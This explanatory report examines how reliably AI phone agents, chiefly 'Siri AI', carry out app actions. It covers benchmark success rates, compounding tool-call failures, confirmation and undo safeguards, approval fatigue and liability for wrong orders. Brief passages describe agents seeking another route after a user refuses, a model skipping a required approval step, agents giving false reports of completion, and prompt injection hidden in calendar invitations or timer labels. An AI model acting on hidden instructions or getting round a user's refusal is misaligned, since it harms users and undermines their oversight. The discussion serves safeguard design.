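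### Consistent success on phone apps

An agent system in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) did far better on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in phone apps. It attempted each task three times and succeeded on 98.0 per cent of attempts. It completed 94.0 per cent of the tasks all three times. The other seven had mixed results, and the averages imply that each failed just once.

These failures didn't cluster, unlike those in the business tasks. The agent succeeded three times in a row on 94 per cent of tasks, as expected if every attempt had an independent 98 per cent chance of success (0.98³). The result shows that high consistency is possible when the tasks are clear and the developers have built the system around them.

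It is harder to know how far this extends to the apps people use most. In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that tests such as AndroidWorld typically use built-in or open-source apps. They built simulated versions of 17 popular commercial apps, including WhatsApp, Amazon and Uber Eats, and wrote 557 tasks for them. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 19 agents they tried, completed 50 per cent of them. The difference from the AndroidWorld results can't be attributed to the apps alone, because the agents were also different and nobody had tuned them for this test.

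### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of inconsistency by changing one thing at a time. Their agents used ordinary desktop software and attempted each task three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts but completed 61 per cent of the tasks on all three.

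The same request can lead to different actions because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. When the researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models, two became more consistent, but the share of tasks that the third completed every time fell from 22 to 17 per cent. When they made cosmetic changes to the computer's screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on all three attempts fell from 61 to 56 per cent.

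Unclear requests were a larger cause. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67 per cent of the tasks every time, and GPT-5 went from 45 to 58 per cent. Letting the agent try again after a simulated user explained the problem raised the rates to 71 and 63 per cent.

This is a reason for Siri AI to ask the user which meaning is right when a request has two plausible ones, such as when either of two favourite pairs of sneakers could be the one to send. The gain from retries is less certain to carry over, because the simulated user knew that the attempt had failed and had information about why, unlike someone who has just received a false report.

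Agents are also more consistent in choosing tools than in filling in the details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs and found a similarity of 0.87 for the sequence of tools but 0.69 for the parameters, where 1 means identical. In the sneakers example, this would mean that Siri AI usually picks the action for sending a message but varies more in what it sends or to whom.

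Some of that variation is harmless, since two wordings of a text message can both be fine. *Skill Roulette* (2026) describes an experiment by Yagubyan with six models. Consistency in the sequence of tools was significantly associated with correct results, but consistency in the arguments was not. A recipient's name needs to be consistent much more than a greeting does, and a single score for all arguments can't separate the two.

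### From one tool call to 32

Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls in a chain. If each call succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* calls in a chain succeed with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per call | 3 calls | 10 calls | 32 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

An assistant that gets each call right 95 per cent of the time would therefore complete a three-call request, such as the one for sneakers, about six times in seven, but the longest chain, at 32 calls, less than one time in five. To complete that chain 90 per cent of the time, it would have to get about 99.7 per cent of calls right, failing on roughly one in 300.

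Real calls are not independent, though. Suppose a coach asks Siri AI to enter a squad in Elite Hoops. If the first player goes in correctly, the rest probably will too, because each one needs the same tools and the same team. In the extreme case, the only possible mistake is picking the wrong team. If the assistant picks the right one 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time, however long it is. The other 5 per cent of the time, every player ends up in the wrong team. Errors that occur together make a chain more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, but a failure can affect more of the chain.

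The results by task length partly support this. On the simulated commercial apps, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 59 per cent of the tasks that take a person up to five steps. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, it would complete about 35 per cent (0.59²) of tasks twice as long. It actually completed 54 per cent of tasks with six to ten steps, but only 28 per cent of those with 11 or more.

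Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. In the business experiment, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts at the hotel tasks, which required 8.8 actions on average, but in only 55 per cent of attempts at a consulting firm's internal support tasks, which required 5.8.

The formula also assumes that one failed call ruins the request, but an agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. If an agent fails at 5 per cent of calls but repairs four out of five of those failures, its effective success rate per call rises from 95 to 99 per cent, and its chance of completing 32 calls rises from 19 to 72 per cent.

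Agents recover from many wrong turns. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 models attempting 169 tasks in ten apps on real Android phones. Of the successful attempts, 51 per cent included a detour or a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering after it left the right path, possibly because it strayed mainly on the hardest tasks. A high success rate therefore does not guarantee that an agent will recover well from its mistakes.

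Most of those detours were presumably easy to undo, since an agent that opens the wrong screen can go back. The researchers treated payments and order submissions as boundaries when they mapped the apps, so their results offer little evidence about recovering from an unwanted purchase. If Siri AI notices that it sent a message to the wrong person, it can apologise, but the message has still been sent.

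For requests that need only a few calls, the success rate of each call matters far more than how failures combine. Even the business tasks averaged only four to nine actions. The 32-call figures are best read as a warning about long, repetitive jobs, especially if the app can't undo completed steps.

### Gemini on Android and OpenAI's Dots

Google's Gemini has been acting in other companies' apps since March 2026. It opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it, and stops just before checkout so the user can confirm the order. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Gemini started with six apps, including Uber and DoorDash. By 12 November the hidden list had 134, though 20 of those were in a test version of Android and others, such as Microsoft Word, didn't yet support these actions.

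At the end of November, Singh (2026) described three errands in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*. Gemini compared Uber prices for a trip to the airport and correctly checked whether they were unusually high. It also added groceries to a basket in Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, though both took some back-and-forth. Singh was satisfied with all three and found that Google's own services worked perfectly.

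Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 44 per cent, by the Wilson formula. Gemini also leaves the payment to the user, who reviews the checkout page first and can catch a wrong item before paying. The experience can therefore be good even if Gemini makes mistakes along the way.

OpenAI announced its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September. They had trouble in the live demonstration, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026). A few days later, Voorhees wrote in *OpenAI's Dots* about using a Dot more and more often. The demonstration and Voorhees's early use are both small samples, and neither involved counting repeated attempts.

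TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, the model that succeeded on every attempt at 46 per cent of the business tasks in the experiments. That figure isn't an estimate of how reliable Dots are, because each Dot has its own cloud computer and surrounding software, and its owner chooses tasks that may be much easier than updating an insurance claim under a long written policy.

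### How much applies to Siri AI

The percentages can't be applied to Siri AI, because it uses Apple's own models, which none of these experiments included. It also works differently from many of the phone agents, which look at a picture of the screen and decide where to tap. Siri AI calls an app's actions directly, so it can't miss a small button, and one call may replace a dozen taps.

An experiment with iPhone apps suggests that this could help a great deal. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 apps and filled them with the messages, bank payments and travel plans of a fictional owner. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 per cent of the 133 tasks when it could see only the screen, and 52 per cent when it also had a text description of the buttons and fields. Even then, it completed only 37 per cent of the tasks that, like the sneakers request, involved several apps, compared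 with 82 per cent of those in a single app.

But direct access doesn't always improve the experience. Gemini can use connectors to act in the background in some apps, much as Siri AI does with its tools. With other companies' apps, Singh found connectors more frustrating than watching Gemini tap through the screen. That is one reviewer's impression, but it fits the business experiment, in which agents with direct access to tools failed mostly because they couldn't recover when a tool didn't work.

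Most of these agents received their requests as text, and speech may lower Siri AI's success rate. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of customer-service tasks in text, while the best voice agent completed 51 per cent with studio-quality sound and 38 per cent with background noise and varied accents. But in *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, Google's Gemini models did equally well with sound and text, while models with openly available weights did about 8 percentage points worse with sound. The effect of speech on Siri AI's success rate is unknown.

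CAR-bench may be the closest of these tests to a voice assistant's daily work, although it too uses text. A language model plays a driver and sends messages to an in-car assistant, which has 58 connected tools and must follow 19 rules, according to *TRACE* (2026). Some requests are ambiguous, and others can lead the assistant to make something up. *Skill Roulette* reports that in the hardest category, leading agents succeeded on all three attempts less than half the time. Siri AI faces similar requests when a user says something ambiguous, such as "change the ride address", or asks for something that no connected app can do.

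Real users also differ from the simulated ones. The customers in the business experiment cooperated and kept the same goal throughout, while a person talking to a phone may misremember a name, change their mind halfway or give up after ten seconds. But people can learn what works and rephrase their requests, which a test with fixed tasks doesn't allow.

Siri AI is more likely to share the kinds of failure found in these experiments than the rates. Agents from several companies became less consistent when a request was unclear, and many failed to recover when a tool returned an error or found nothing. Siri AI also relies on language models to choose tools and interpret the results, so Apple would have to design against the same problems.

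Nobody appears to have published repeated trials of Siri AI by early December 2026, either with Apple's own apps or with the new tools. A useful trial would report how many times each request succeeded as well as the average, so that developers could find the actions that never work and fix or remove them.

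## Which app actions can tolerate these failures

Even without a published failure rate, a user can work out how many failures a particular action could tolerate. The loss depends on how often the action goes wrong, how often the user notices in time, and what an unnoticed error costs. For *N* requests, the expected loss is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *c*,

where *p* is the share of requests that go wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the user notices in time, and *c* is the cost of each error that slips through.

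### The price of 100 orders

Suppose, with made-up figures, that Siri AI places 100 orders and gets 4 wrong. Each error costs $30 and the user notices none of them in time, so the loss is $120. If Siri AI asks for confirmation before every order and the user catches three of the four errors, the loss falls to $30. At 15 seconds each, the confirmations take 25 minutes in total, which most people would accept to save $90.

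The same check isn't worthwhile for a grocery list. Suppose Siri AI again gets 4 requests in 100 wrong, the user would notice half of the errors anyway, and each of the others causes $2 worth of inconvenience. The total loss is $4. A confirmation that catches three-quarters of the errors would save only $3, and few people would answer 100 questions to save that much.

Some harms are hard to quantify, such as a private message reaching an employer. The formula also ignores the effort needed to fix errors that the user notices in time.

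### Four actions compared

The table compares Apple's three examples of the new app actions with a simpler one, adding an item to a list.

| Action | Silent failure | Wrong action | False report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a delivery | The user opens the app instead | Siri AI looks up another parcel | The user stays home on the wrong day |
| Adding an item to a list | The item is missing at the shop | The item goes on the wrong list | The user stops trying to remember the item |
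| Booking a reservation | No table, and perhaps none left later | A table on the wrong night, perhaps with a cancellation fee | The guests arrive and have no table |
| Placing an order | Nothing is on its way, but the user can't be sure of that | The user pays for the wrong goods | The user waits for goods that nobody is sending |

Checking a delivery changes nothing, so the user can safely ask again. Only a false report is likely to do much harm, and a link to the shop's email, like the one podfeet got with her pickup time, makes that easy to catch.

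Mistakes in adding to a list are also easy to correct, although the user may not notice them until they are in the shop. Siri can make separate mistakes when it reads the list back, as it did with the shopper whose grocery list it only partly read out.

Mistakes in reservations and orders are more serious, but users can usually catch them without relying on Siri AI, because a restaurant or shop normally sends its own confirmation by email or text. If none arrives, the user has a reason to doubt Siri AI's report, and if one arrives with the wrong date, the user can correct the booking. The user may have weeks to spot a mistake in a table booked for next month, but only a few minutes to spot one in an order for a hot meal.

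The terms of the purchase can matter more than the type of action. A mistake in a non-refundable hotel reservation, for example, could cost more than a mistake in a week's grocery order.

The next table uses the formula to calculate the highest tolerable error rate, assuming the user will accept an average loss of 10 cents per request. The figures for unnoticed errors and costs are again invented. The last column shows how many attempts without a failure would demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below this limit.

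| Action | Errors unnoticed | Cost of each | Highest tolerable error rate | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a delivery | 50% | $1 | 20% | 14 |
| Adding an item to a list | 50% | $2 | 10% | 29 |
| Booking a reservation | 25% | $40 | 1% | 299 |
| Placing an order | 100% | $30 | 0.33% | About 900 |

An owner could test the two actions where errors do little harm in an afternoon. For the two where errors do more harm, 125 requests, the number in Pogue's test, would be too few even if all of them succeeded. A confirmation step that catches three errors in four makes testing easier, because it raises the tolerable error rate for orders from 0.33 to 1.3 per cent.

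### When Siri AI asks before acting

*Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's June developer conference, describes how the system decides whether to ask the user before running an action. After Siri chooses an action but before the app runs it, the system evaluates the risk based on the fixed risk of that type of action and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the app's code never runs. Apple assigns the fixed risk through its schemas. For example, an app that adopts the schema for deleting photos automatically gets a "destructive" rating.

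Whether other people can see the content also matters. In a second talk, Apple (2026) explains that Siri may change a personal calendar event without asking but ask before changing a lunch with other guests. The developer has to mark such content as shared, because Siri otherwise treats it as private and may not ask. If the developer of a family shopping app forgets to do this, Siri AI may change everyone's list without asking.

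Many orders and bookings won't fit a schema, so the developer's choices matter more. In the forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer explained that a developer who doesn't use a schema can request confirmation in the app's own code. On its *requestConfirmation()* page, Apple advises doing so before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". If the user cancels, the method produces an error, which normally ends the action.

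The June talk came before custom tools, so Siri AI may now confirm some of them automatically too. Rijo notes that Apple warns Siri's behaviour may change during the preview. A shop that wants a confirmation before every order should therefore write it into the ordering tool.

An instruction in a skill is not enough to enforce a sequence of steps, because Siri can still call a tool directly, according to notes by Gubarenko (2026) in *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*. Apple's engineers advised developers to combine steps that must happen in a fixed order into one tool. For example, a single tool for placing orders could calculate the price, ask for approval and only then charge the card, so the model could not skip the approval step.

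Apple presents these checks as protection against attackers. Its security talk treats prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in content such as a calendar invitation, as the main danger. The checks therefore depend on how much harm an action could do, not on how unsure Siri AI is about the request. When Siri is unsure, it may separately ask the user to clarify, for example by choosing between contacts with similar names. If it is confident but wrong about a low-risk action, it may not ask the user anything.

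A confirmation that appears every time also makes it safe to repeat a request that got no response. If a shop's app always asks before it charges the card, a user who hears nothing knows the order can't have gone through. Apple says only that Siri "may" confirm actions with side effects, so the user can't draw that conclusion when the app relies on automatic confirmations.

### Unlocking, undoing and showing the result

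A developer can require the user to unlock the phone before a custom action runs. For an action that uses a schema, Apple sets a minimum requirement, which the developer can only make stricter. Requiring an unlock protects against someone who picks up a locked phone and talks to Siri, but not against a mistake in the owner's request.

According to an answer in the forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, the system decides when to ask for confirmation and when to require unlocking based on its assessment of risk at the time. That could explain why podfeet has to unlock her iPhone for some reminders and not for others. If so, the behaviour is deliberate, but it will still seem inconsistent to an owner who can't see the assessment.

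Apple's *App Intents updates* lists an interface called UndoableIntent, which lets a developer make an action reversible after it has run. The developer decides which actions can be undone and has to write the code that reverses them. Removing an item from a list is easy, but reversing an order means cancelling it with the shop, which may be impossible once the parcel has left.

By default, Siri also writes the report of what happened. The developer can supply the wording instead, or a card that appears on the screen. Apple advises that the spoken version should make sense without the screen, since the user may be wearing earphones. A sentence the app builds from its own records, such as "Ordered one pair, size 8, for $90", is less likely to be false than one a language model writes.

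Apps can also supply a plain description of an error, so users can see that an action failed. The system has traditionally stopped an app's background task after about 30 seconds, which is a problem for slow actions. According to *App Intents in iOS 27*, developers can now ask for more time if the app keeps reporting its progress. The user gets a progress bar and can also get a stop button.

| Safeguard | Silent failure | Wrong action | False report |
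| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation | Helps only if the app always asks | Catches errors that the user spots on the card | No help |
| Unlocking | No help | Stops requests by someone else | No help |
| Undo | No help | Reverses errors that the user notices in time | No help |
| Result or error message from the app | Helps if the request reached the app | Reveals the error afterwards | Helps if the app writes the text |

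All of these safeguards can miss an omission, such as the items left out of an order based on a half-read shopping list.

### Whether people read what they approve

A confirmation helps only if the user reads it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 unpaid volunteers, who acted as reviewers for an AI agent. Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens and judged 12 requests. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke the user's instructions, for example by sending an auditor raw invoice data when the user had allowed only totals.

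| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the summary was better than the plain history. Its adjusted benefit was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from a 19.7-point benefit to a 3.8-point disadvantage.

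If users caught wrong orders at these rates, the loss on the 100 orders in the example would be $66 with the short description and $29 with the summary. These losses don't include the correct orders that users would also reject, about 8 of the 96 with the short description and 14 with the summary.

Real users could do better than the volunteers. The two simpler screens didn't show the volunteers the user's instructions, but someone who asked for size 8 ten seconds ago will probably notice a 9. The unsafe requests were also planted violations, and two-thirds of them made sense only in light of earlier steps, while a wrong size is visible on the card itself.

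But real users could also do worse, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the volunteers made only 12 decisions each. If 4 orders in 100 are wrong, a user will typically approve many correct ones before seeing a wrong one, and may have stopped reading them by then.

Evidence from people who use AI agents at work suggests that this does happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic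 approval leads to damage.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An assistant that asks less often after repeated approvals could therefore drop a check just when the user has stopped paying attention. The study recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. An order card could include a line such as "You can cancel free of charge until 6 pm".

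The study also found that refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents are built to look for another way. In App Intents, cancelling stops the action, but Apple's description doesn't rule out Siri AI then trying a different tool.

These people faced far more prompts than someone who orders groceries twice a week, so the habit may develop more slowly with Siri AI. It could develop faster if many apps show prompts for minor actions.

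### The case for fewer questions

People use a voice assistant largely because their hands or eyes are busy. A cook who has to dry their hands and tap a card gains little over using the app. A spoken question avoids the tap, but listeners can't skim it, and reading out an order of 20 groceries takes a long time. Apple advises developers to "ask clarifying questions sparingly".

Security concerns can lead Siri to ask for confirmation even when a request looks harmless. Apple's security talk gives the example of a kitchen timer, because an attacker could hide instructions in its label for Siri to read later. The system asks only when the current situation makes this likely enough to matter, but users are unlikely to understand why a timer needs confirmation.

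People also make mistakes when they tap, so an assistant can be as good as its user without being perfect. If one in 100 orders placed by hand is wrong, the buyer doesn't notice, and the mistake again costs $30, the loss is $30 per 100 orders, the same as for Siri AI with confirmations in the example. However, someone who taps through a shop sees the product, price and address on the way, which gives them several chances to notice an error that they wouldn't get with a spoken request.

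Asking fewer questions can also preserve most of the protection. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Each person tried an agent that asked for a check only at the end and one that also asked at chosen points along the way. With the intermediate checks, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time on average, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. In an earlier, smaller study, one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

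When a coach adds 20 players to a team, the best time to ask a question is probably right after Siri AI picks the team. Gubarenko reports that Apple's engineers also recommend tools that handle many items in one call, and such a tool could show the whole squad on one card. But Zhou and colleagues measured time, so their result applies best to work that the user can redo. A payment needs to be checked beforehand, even if that is slower.

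Developers can also ask users to confirm only the actions where an error would be expensive. Suppose the 100 orders consist of 80 small ones, where an error costs $5, and 20 large ones, where it costs $130. The average is still $30, and if 4 per cent of each group are wrong, the expected loss is still $120. If users confirm only the large orders, and this catches three-quarters of the errors in them, the expected loss falls to $42. Those 20 confirmations save $78, compared with $90 for confirming all 100 orders.

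The user could set such a limit in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background wrote one standing rule for each type of consequence before a simulated day with an agent. A similar rule for Siri AI might allow grocery orders up to $20 and require it to ask the user before doing anything else. Software outside the model would have to enforce the rule.

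*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that the commercial agents it examined often made users choose between many prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control. Automatic checks can work well, though. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden actions without asking anyone. For one agent, it cut the share of attempts with an unsafe effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. That monitor enforced explicit instructions, and such a check cannot stop an agent from buying the wrong sneakers if the user wanted the blue ones but didn't say so.

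An app can also delay an action instead of asking the user to confirm it. *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, a developer's proposal, would keep payments, messages and other irreversible actions from taking effect until a separate check has approved the specific amount or recipient. More simply, a shop could send the receipt and then hold each Siri order for ten minutes. If that let the user catch two of the four wrong orders, the loss would fall from $120 to $60 without any confirmations.

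### Who pays for a mistaken order

Apple doesn't appear to have said who pays when Siri AI orders the wrong thing. When the preview opened, Apple had not published the terms and usage policies for the new app actions, and the existing rules offer little guidance. In the forum thread *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer reported searching Apple's agreements for references to Siri or App Intents and finding only Section J of the Apple Developer Program License Agreement. The developer noted that Apple Maps has its own detailed terms and asked whether Siri does too.

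A customer will probably go to the shop first, since it received a valid order from the customer's own account. The shop's return policy may resolve the problem without anyone deciding whose fault it was. Returns work for shoes, but not for a meal that has already arrived or a ticket to last night's concert.

When the shop refuses, the confirmation card could be important evidence. If it showed size 9 and the customer approved it, the shop can argue that the customer accepted the order. If it showed size 8 and the shop sent a 9, the shop or its app is at fault. The hardest case is when Siri AI filled in the wrong size and nobody asked the customer to check.

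Working out what happened may be hard because the evidence is in several places. The customer's Siri history contains the request, and the shop's log contains the order it received, but only Apple can investigate how Siri AI turned one into the other. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple whether it supports a record of actions taken through Siri AI, and what happens when a chain of actions stops partway. The Apple engineer who replied was answering questions about a different framework and sent the developer to the main forum. Until Apple provides such a record, a shop can at least save the details it received from Siri AI, the text of the confirmation, and when the customer approved it.
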